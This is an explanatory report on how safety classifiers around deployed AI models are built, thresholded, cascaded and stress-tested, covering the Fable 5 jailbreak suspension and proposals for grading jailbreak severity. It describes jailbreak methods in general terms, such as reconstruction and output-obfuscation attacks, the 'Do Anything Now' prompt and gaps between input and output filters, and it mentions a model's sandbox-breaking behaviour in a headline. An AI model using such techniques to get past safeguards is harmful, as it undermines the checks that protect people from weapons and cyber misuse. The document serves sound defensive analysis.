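# How the Robustness of Domain-Specific Safety Classifiers Is Tested in Deployed AI Models

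## What is a domain-specific safety classifier, and what happens when it fires?

A domain-specific safety classifier is an automated system that judges whether a request to an AI model, or the model's response, falls in one blocked category, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It is separate from the main model's training. When it flags something, the user may get a refusal, part of an answer, or an answer from a weaker model.

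Safety classifiers can affect who gets to use a model, as Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos show. The *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes the two as configurations of one model with identical weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can use Fable, and its classifiers block or divert certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, so Anthropic offers it only to people and organisations it has vetted. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), the company's product head, Dianne Na Penn, attributed the timing of Fable's release to growing confidence in the guardrails.

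### Why add a classifier to a model that already refuses

Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, but prompts called jailbreaks can get past this and other safeguards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Many of the prompts copied the most effective attacks then known, so the 86% rate applies to someone who knows many effective jailbreaks, not to an ordinary user.

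A second layer also helps because it can fail in different cases from the first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives this as the company's reason for training the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test in which the classifiers made up for weaker refusal training. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, received several variants of OpenAI's next flagship model before release. An early variant with the biology classifiers switched off rarely refused requests in a test on evading biological screening, although earlier models had refused under the same conditions. Every variant with full production safeguards refused the task. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test.

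Safety classifiers focus on narrow domains because of the kind of harm at stake. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic argued that models of this class offer substantial uplift in cybersecurity and research biology, meaning that people can do things with them that they could not do with other available tools, such as a search engine. Much advanced work in both fields is also dual use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful purposes. A security engineer and an intruder can ask exactly the same question. A general filter has to separate legitimate requests from harmful ones in every field at once, while a filter for one field can follow detailed rules written for that field. A developer can also lift a single-field filter for one group of users and leave the others on. Anthropic planned to do this in its first access programme for biologists, removing the biology and chemistry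 safeguards but keeping the cyber safeguards.

Fable 5 launched with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which is the large-scale harvesting of a model's outputs to train a competing model.

### How a developer builds one

Anthropic starts with a constitution, a written set of rules for what content the classifier should allow and block. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. These examples matter because they are similar. A list of banned words would miss paraphrases and translations, and it would also block a lot of harmless chemistry.

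A language model then writes many prompts and answers for every class of content in the constitution, both permitted and forbidden. Anthropic expands this synthetic set by translating examples into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that it includes disguised forbidden requests as well as plain ones. Anthropic trains the classifier, which is also a language model, on these examples. It also uses a fixed set of harmless queries from a contractor in training to reduce false alarms. If testers find a new kind of attack, the developer can amend the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

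Anthropic built the cyber classifiers around Fable 5.1 using a variant of this method. It started with exchanges that broke its cyber rules and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most. It then added attacks from its automated red-teamers, programs that try to break a safeguard to find its weaknesses, and repeated the cycle. It weighted the data toward long agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps, because it regards those as the route to widespread abuse.

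A trained classifier gives each piece of text a score, and its developer chooses the threshold above which it acts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) sets the threshold so that the classifier refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This method starts from the rate of false alarms the developer will tolerate, and the resulting threshold determines the share of attacks caught. The threshold also depends on who is in the sample. A rate of 0.1% across general chat can hide a much higher rate among virologists, whose ordinary questions score closer to the threshold.

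### Recall, false positives and the safety margin

Two rates describe how a classifier performs at a given threshold. Recall is the share of in-scope harmful examples that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless examples that it flags. The table uses made-up counts for one classifier at two thresholds, tested on 100 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones.

| Threshold | Harmful requests flagged (of 100) | Harmless requests flagged (of 10,000) | Recall | False positive rate |
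|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 90 | 20 | 90% | 0.2% |
| Lower | 98 | 150 | 98% | 1.5% |

Lowering the threshold blocks eight more harmful requests, but also 130 more harmless ones. A developer who does this deliberately is widening the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests blocked so that fewer harmful ones get through. The change doesn't make the classifier any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

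Anthropic chose a wider margin for the cyber classifiers on Fable 5.1 than for those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, citing Fable's stronger cyber skills. That card defines a false positive as a use that the classifier "is not intended to block", which excludes harmless requests inside the deliberate margin, although the definition above includes them. A developer using the card's definition can therefore report fewer false positives while blocking many harmless requests by design.

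Biology is the clearest example of a wide margin. Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons, but with Fable 5 it diverted most requests related to biology and chemistry. Anthropic said it did this because it was worried about well-resourced actors seeking help with highly risky research, and because models had become better at real scientific tasks. As evidence of that improvement, it described a test in which models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which are used to carry gene therapies into cells. The Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. Anthropic called the safeguards overly broad and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner. It has since announced an update that it says substantially reduces false positives.

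### From two filters to a cascade

The first version of the design, from early 2025, used one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the model's output as it was generated. The output classifier did not have access to the prompt. Anthropic found that the two classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Attackers could exploit the gap between the two. Cunningham and colleagues describe reconstruction attacks, which split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, and output obfuscation attacks, which get the model to answer in disguised language that looks harmless unless read with the question. Both tend to make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. The researchers found the difference between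 the two attacks more worrying than the average loss was reassuring, because it suggested that a patient attacker could find a disguise that barely reduces the model's capability.

The exchange classifier reads the response together with the prompt that produced it. It first assesses the prompt alone, then checks the response in batches of tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) as the model produces them. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier worked well in the new role. Red-teamers found serious breaks at less than half the earlier rate, but the system cost 50% more to run than its predecessor because a larger model had to read every word of output.

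A cascade saves compute by screening all traffic with a lightweight first stage and passing only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate but more compute-intensive second stage. A first-stage flag triggers the second stage, not a refusal, so the first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The first stage was a language model about a third the size of the second, but it used roughly 77% of the compute because it read everything.

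The next step was to replace that first stage with a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations. These are the numbers the model computes anyway while producing each token. A linear probe multiplies them by a set of learned weights, adds a constant, and turns the sum into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the activations at the current token, W and b are learned, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters. Running even a small separate language model, with 4 billion parameters, takes about 8 billion operations per token.

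A probe that works during an answer has to score every token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two conversations share the same harmless opening and one later turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 50% throughout that opening. To address this, the researchers averaged the probe's raw scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one stray spike could not set off an alarm. They also weighted the training penalty at each position by the exponential of its averaged score. Positions with low scores then count for almost nothing, while a confident alarm in a harmless conversation carries a heavy penalty, which suits a system in which a single flag cuts off everything that follows.

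The production version runs the probe on all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from a small Claude model. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining them works because they make different mistakes. Across recorded jailbreak attempts, the scores of the probe and the external classifier agreed less closely than those of two external classifiers did. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final output. The comparison of probes with classifiers does not establish this, because it used about 7,000 recorded exchanges rather than attackers targeting the probe. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, which is a drawback in a safeguard for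 biology.

If the two-filter system uses 100 units of compute, the exchange classifier uses 150, the first cascade 27.8 and the production system 3.5. The first stage accounted for 77% of the first cascade's compute. Subtracting that share and sending 5.5% of traffic to the second stage instead of 10% leaves about 3.5 units. Compared with running a model without classifiers, the added compute fell from 23.7% with the two-filter system to roughly 1% with the production system, which is low enough for a developer to screen every exchange.

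The published figures come from work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5.1's cyber safeguard has the same two stages. Anthropic says a probe escalates anything it flags as related to cybersecurity to a language-model classifier, and the results of both determine whether it is blocked.

### What happens after a flag

The simplest outcome is refusal. The classifier flags the prompt and the main model never answers.

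If the classifier detects a problem only in the response, the system stops the answer midway, but the user keeps what they have already read. Cunningham and colleagues still counted an attack as defeated in their recorded tests if the classifier fired at any point in the response, and they acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

Deferral, or fallback, sends a flagged request to a less capable model. Fable 5 sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user each time. In Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, requests flagged for cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8 in most applications, while those flagged for biology now go to the newer Opus 5, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Developers using the model's API must configure the fallback themselves.

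Deferral makes a wide safety margin less disruptive, because a biology student whose harmless question triggers the classifier still gets a competent answer from a weaker model. The safeguard then has to keep users from getting more harmful help than the weaker model would give. Anthropic found that the classifiers fired consistently across all its tests of cyber capability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them. It concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cyber tasks beyond the older model. This reasoning applies only to requests the classifiers catch, since any they miss reach the full model.

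The last possible consequence comes later and affects the account. With Fable 5, Anthropic introduced a rule that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to help it find new jailbreaks, detect attacks spread over many requests, and identify false positives. A classifier that looks at one conversation at a time can miss a plan split across many. Anthropic is preparing a system that will run the monitoring on data stored in a business customer's own infrastructure, and until it is ready, eligible customers can keep using Fable 5.2 with no data retention.

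### Access for vetted users

A safeguard that blocks dual-use work will block some of the people best placed to defend against attacks. Developers usually address this through trusted access, in which they check a user's identity and occupation, then relax particular safeguards for that user. Mythos 5 went first to the cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme run in collaboration with the US government. For the current versions, security teams apply for trusted access through a Cyber Verification Program and biologists through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

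Vetting users moves part of the risk from the classifier to the identity check. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes stolen accounts and approved users who go beyond their approved work. If a classifier's cyber rules are relaxed for an account, they are also relaxed for anyone who takes over that account.

### The arrangements at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's current flagship models are GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates both Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's framework, and High for biology and chemistry, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. The September card for GPT-6 Astra describes the safeguards in more detail. The model's trained refusals come first, then monitors that run while people use the model, then offline detection that can lead to a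 ban. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra by switching the biology classifiers on and off separately from the model's own refusals, which confirms that the two layers are separate in that model.

For biology, OpenAI worries less about any single answer that gets past one layer, because it expects that someone trying to build a weapon would need repeated, tailored help with many steps. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans together to wear that person down. For cyber misuse, OpenAI assesses the risk of a whole operation or campaign, because a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools into an attack.

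OpenAI's classifiers also form a cascade. Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2025 OpenAI document that describes a fast first classifier, which determines only whether content relates to biology, followed by a system that uses more compute. They contrast this with their own first stage, which checks directly for jailbreak attempts. This difference has since narrowed, because the probe on Fable 5.1 escalates traffic for being cyber-related.

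The companies differ more clearly in how they treat suspicious accounts. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that it can switch on for users it considers high risk. When this boundary is on, the model refuses most dual-use cyber requests that it would normally accept, and the monitors take in more context. OpenAI can therefore tighten the model's own behaviour for one account, whereas Fable's safeguards route a flagged request to another model. GPT-6 Astra also runs under a separate monitor that watches for harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative, rather than misuse by a user.

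OpenAI also has trusted access. *Path to Astra*, published before the launch, describes OpenAI's plan to give its most advanced cyber capabilities first to a group of testers and then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access among the safeguards on a specialised life sciences model.

Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes the company's arrangement in broader terms, as a combination of training the model itself and "out-of-model mitigations". These are safety filters and conditional system instructions, extra directions that steer the model in certain situations. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, ties the strength of its precautions to critical capability levels, the points at which a model could enable severe harm, and applies some mitigations before a model reaches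 them. In April 2026 it added another set of tracked capability levels in certain domains. For cyber risk, its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* focuses on how much a model could reduce the cost of a high-impact attack.

Gemini 3 Pro reached the framework's alert threshold for cyber capability. Google gave its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, additional cyber testing and kept mitigations active for both cyber and weapons-related risks, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a second-hand summary of Google's document. These accounts predate Gemini 4. They show that Google surrounds its models with filters and treats the two domains separately, but give no threshold or running cost for those filters to compare with the figures for Anthropic's cascade.

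## What is the classifier meant to block, and what counts as a break?

Testers measure a classifier's robustness by counting how often forbidden material gets through, so they need to know exactly what the developer forbids. For example, Anthropic doesn't try to stop people from tricking Claude into revealing its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, even though many people would call that a jailbreak. The company publishes the prompts itself. It also leaves some crimes outside the scope of its cyber classifiers, including theft from cryptocurrency wallets and scams that involve no malware. If Fable helps with one of these, a tester can't count that as a failure of the cyber classifier.

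Anthropic published this scope in early July 2026, along with a draft scale for grading jailbreaks. A few weeks earlier, the US government had restricted the company's newest models because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was.

### Four categories of cyber use

For Fable 5, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly harmless.

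| Category | Intended response | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Block every request | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system through its computers |
| High-risk dual use | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts | Penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a system); writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) |
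| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin | Scanning systems that anyone can reach online; finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find |
| Benign use | Allow | Debugging; installing patches; responding to an attack |

Activities in the prohibited category are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. But Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of these techniques, such as evading detection software. It blocks them anyway because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks.

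High-risk dual-use activities, such as getting into a network and moving from machine to machine, are routine work for security professionals. This work differs from an intrusion in who does it and with whose permission, and a classifier that reads only the text of an exchange can't verify either.

Vulnerability finding falls into both dual-use categories. Anthropic wants Fable to help defenders scan their own code, and it cites the security community's long-held view that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. It therefore blocks vulnerability finding only when it is "high-uplift", meaning that other widely available models can't easily find the same flaws. Anthropic also blocks automatic exploit generation.

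The high-uplift rule is hard for a classifier to apply. A request to check a program for bugs reads the same whether the program contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only a few experts could spot, and often nobody knows which until the model has checked the program. The rule also depends on other companies' products, so some requests move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one when a rival releases a better model.

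Other distinctions are just as fine. For example, Anthropic prohibits debugging malware but treats reverse engineering it (taking it apart to learn how it works) as benign.

Because the boundaries are this fine, the safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and sometimes part of the benign one. Neither blocking nor answering a low-risk request is necessarily an error. Test results are therefore easy to misread, because they depend on how the tester labels these requests. The same classifier will appear to have many misses if the tester labels them harmful, and many false alarms if the tester labels them harmless.

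Anthropic says the categories describe its current intentions and may change as it learns from real use. A recall figure therefore applies only to the version of the categories the testers used.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by how far they get past these boundaries. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifier, but the request falls inside the safety margin, so the answer is very unlikely to help anyone do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic usually considers this kind low to moderate in severity, because the attacker can do little else with the technique. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

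A simple count of jailbreaks would treat three hypothetical results against Fable's cyber classifier alike, even though they differ in severity. One prompt gets the model to list the public services running on a company's website. Another gets it to write a working exploit for one program but fails with every other program. A third works with almost any request, whether for ransomware or exploits.

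A wider margin can also increase the number of successful jailbreaks, even as the most dangerous requests become harder to get through, because it gives people more harmless requests to unblock. It also gives the developer more room to call a break minor, because the developer decides where the margin ends. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then to be minor, and said that nobody had found a universal one.

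*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses "universal" differently from Anthropic. It calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works on many different requests, even in unrelated domains. Its example is "Do Anything Now", an early ChatGPT prompt that unlocked answers about hacking, weapons and prohibited sexual content. A technique that unblocked all of cybersecurity but nothing in biology would be universal under Anthropic's definition, but CNAS would rank it below one that worked in both domains. Anthropic's definition is more useful for testing a classifier that covers a single domain, but a reader who sees "no universal jailbreak" needs to know which definition the writer used.

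### How earlier tests defined success

Earlier tests used a fixed list of questions. In Anthropic's first large trial of constitutional classifiers, reported in 2025, red-teamers received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten. The researchers judged the level of detail by comparing the answers with those of an unguarded model.

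This comparison rules out jailbreaks that beat the classifier but impair the model so much that its chemistry is vague or incorrect.

A fixed list gives testers a clear pass mark and lets them compare one version of a classifier with the next, but it covers only a sample of the domain. The pass mark can also hide partial failures. A technique that gets four of the ten answers does not meet the pass mark, although a real attacker may have needed only one of those four. CNAS makes a related point about Anthropic's January 2026 results, in which red-teamers found no universal jailbreak but did find non-universal ones. The method also suits questions better than actions. In much cyber misuse, a model works through a long task, probing a system and retrying when something fails, so there is no single answer to mark.

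Another approach is to measure what a break costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, reports how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get each of four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not break.

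Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive. The two statements can both be true, because a model can withstand one group of attackers with a certain budget and fail against another.

A test that compares a jailbroken model with an unguarded one also does not account for what an attacker could get elsewhere. A break counts in full even if a weaker model with no safeguards gives the same answer.

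### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale instead grades a jailbreak by the uplift it gives an attacker. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. According to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article about the proposal, the scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

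The five levels are CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level, or makes experts much faster |
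| Breadth of capability gain | How many offensive tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

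Capability gain depends on whether a technique's output would help an expert hacker or only a novice, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. One technique might produce exploits that would help an expert but take days of careful prompting. Another might work immediately for anyone but produce only beginner's material.

The reliability of the output also affects capability gain. If a jailbroken model writes 50 supposed exploits and only two work, the attacker needs expert judgement to pick them out, so the score is lower.

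The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the initial level unless capability gain is zero. In that case, the assessor stops scoring and rates the finding CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Without this rule, a famous prompt that gets a model to repeat a textbook could score points on the other three axes. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes an example from each end of the scale. Anthropic gives CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to a jailbreak that produces a harmless database attack found in common tutorials.

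The initial level is also a floor. Assessors can raise it if they think the calculation understates the real danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising a level:

- The jailbreak produced something dangerous enough to need a response on its own, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no quick way to fix it.
- It becomes much more dangerous in combination with other jailbreaks that are still open.

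The first reason makes up for a weakness in adding scores together. A technique that worked only once, after weeks of effort, and was known only to its finder would score low on three of the four axes, even if it had produced a way into millions of servers.

The floor stops a developer from reducing a grade after the calculation, but not from giving low scores in the first place. A technique scores zero on the discoverability axis if a trusted reporter keeps the details confidential, so developers have an incentive to lower grades by requiring their testers to stay silent. A leak could then raise a grade even if neither the model nor the technique had changed.

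Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banking systems, it says it will start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity.

### The same jailbreak at two dates

Log4Shell is a vulnerability in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, that let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. It became public in December 2021. In each of three hypothetical cases Anthropic describes, someone jailbreaks a model and the model finds Log4Shell.

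The model behaves in essentially the same way in all three cases, but the scores differ. Two of the cases are set in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw then. The jailbreak gives an attacker something they couldn't get elsewhere, so the assessor also scores the other three axes and the jailbreak gets a higher level. The third case is set today, when the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. Capability gain is zero, so the scoring stops at CJS-0.

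A CJS level needs a date because levels will tend to fall as other models catch up, even if nobody improves the classifier. If one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's models become less severe on this scale. That makes sense for judging how much extra harm a jailbreak can do, because the attacker could use that model instead. But the scale doesn't measure robustness. In the Log4Shell cases, the classifier fails just as badly at CJS-0 as at the higher levels.

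### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Within days, according to CNAS, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable. Anthropic says the Amazon researchers found a way to prompt the model into identifying software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using the two models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. CNAS says the government had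 never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

According to CNAS, Anthropic called the problem "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only "verbal evidence". The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS also says that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

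Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and tested whether other models could do the same. Many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only unblocked routine defensive work inside the safety margin. If that is right, the capability gain was zero and the finding would be CJS-0 on the draft scale, even though it led to Fable being unavailable for nearly three weeks.

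The government still had reason to be concerned. Anthropic's published comparison shows that weaker models could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, but not that the technique would fail to reveal harder ones in other software. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the capabilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe any tests of the technique on harder targets. The consequences could be serious if Anthropic was wrong, because it says the underlying model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Officials decided three days after the release, and Anthropic didn't publish its comparison until June 30.

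The order was poorly suited to the problem. It applied to foreign engineers who had no interest in the jailbreak, but it didn't prohibit Americans from using Fable, including any who wanted to misuse it.

Anthropic responded by training a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the report. On June 26, the government approved restoring access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day.

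Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It says the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but without enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure featured prominently in news coverage, including *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). It measures recall against one known technique, and Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it is based on. A classifier trained to catch a technique should be good at catching it, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block new techniques, or an attacker who keeps changing the old one until it works.

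Resilient Cyber reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement says only that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and judged them strong.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic lists debugging as a benign use, so it accepted more false positives in the category it least wants to block to stop a technique it considered harmless. The Resilient Cyber article reports a similar problem. Its writer was using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks when the classifier fired and Opus 4.8 took over.

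*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as strong as the previous model's.

### Who should grade a jailbreak?

The published evidence that the June jailbreak was minor came mainly from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting its models back online. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models. They argue that developers often use secret rubrics that differ between companies, and that developers have an incentive to understate severity because they like to say their models withstood outside testing. Gleave's organisation tests models for many developers before release. According to the article, these developers listen to the organisation's findings but dispute their severity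 and don't guarantee that they will act on them.

Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, had a worse experience with xAI, now SpaceXAI. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want other developers to help extend it to other catastrophic risks. They also want researchers to be able to appeal a grade to an independent expert, and developers to publish statistics on how often they overrule those experts. They propose that an independent organisation eventually receive and grade reports, modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988.

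As of August 2026, the options for reporting a jailbreak depended on the company and the domain. Anyone could report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 to Anthropic without signing a confidentiality agreement, but Anthropic didn't pay for reports. For jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and similar weapons, both Anthropic and OpenAI required researchers to join a closed programme, sign a confidentiality agreement and accept being graded on a rubric they couldn't see. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, although Google was helping to draft the CJS scale.

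CNAS proposes a larger role for the government, with CAISI and the National Security Agency reproducing each reported jailbreak, trying variants of it, testing it on other companies' models and assessing its severity. Testing variants would address the main gap in the June evidence by helping to show whether a technique could do more than the original report demonstrated.

CNAS also proposes its own four axes. Three of them, universality, unlocks and diffusion, roughly match breadth, capability gain and discoverability on the CJS scale. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. CNAS cites Anthropic's report that the UK AI Security Institute developed a single-exchange jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours, but took days to extend it to longer agentic work. CNAS doesn't say what that jailbreak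 unblocked, so it is hard to tell whether it fits Anthropic's view that the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 were minor.

Resilient Cyber argues that a severity score is not enough by itself, whoever assigns it. For years, security teams used CVSS scores to decide which software flaws to fix first. The newsletter cites research that found this no better than picking flaws at random, because a score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected system. A jailbreak score has a similar limitation, since the same technique is much more dangerous against a model that controls a company's servers than against a customer service chatbot.

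The newsletter also says that a scale maintained by AI developers will lack credibility, and favours combining the scale with an existing project at OWASP, a software security organisation. The writer discloses being a founding member of that project, whose other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and US government agencies.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of the CJS axes. A shared scale could make grades easier to compare between companies, but it wouldn't by itself make the grading independent of them.

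## How well do classifiers separate harmful from harmless requests on test sets?

Before anyone attacks a classifier, its developer usually measures its recall and false positive rate on a fixed test set, a collection of requests or conversations each labelled harmful or harmless. The test is easy to repeat, and it lets the developer compare two versions on the same examples. But the result depends heavily on which examples are in the set and who labelled them.

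### Where the examples and labels come from

Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, so developers have to collect or invent them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a typical mixture. Some examples are borderline or plausibly dangerous conversations from real use, and others are cases that OpenAI's investigators found and wanted the system to catch. Synthetic examples cover behaviour that OpenAI hadn't seen in real use. OpenAI employees and experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples.

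The choice of harmless examples matters just as much, because almost any classifier can tell a request for ransomware from a request for a cake recipe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's tests of cyber probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tests include "hard negatives", harmless security requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a well-known data breach happened. Security experts chose and labelled the short hard negatives. The researchers also generated conversations that start innocently and turn malicious, and similar ones that stay harmless.

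Dual-use examples are the hardest to label because the right answer depends on the developer's policy. Some testers leave them out. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a 2025 comparison of misuse detectors by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, sorted prompts into benign, borderline and harmful, then excluded the borderline ones from its overall score. This makes the score less dependent on disputed labels, but it also removes the requests that classifiers are most likely to get wrong.

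Human labellers disagree even when the categories are clear. In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) had two people judge whether each answer to a weapons-related prompt was safe, and settled disagreements by arbitration. The two people's agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.87, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. That is a good score, but if half the answers were unsafe, the two people still disagreed on about one answer in 15.

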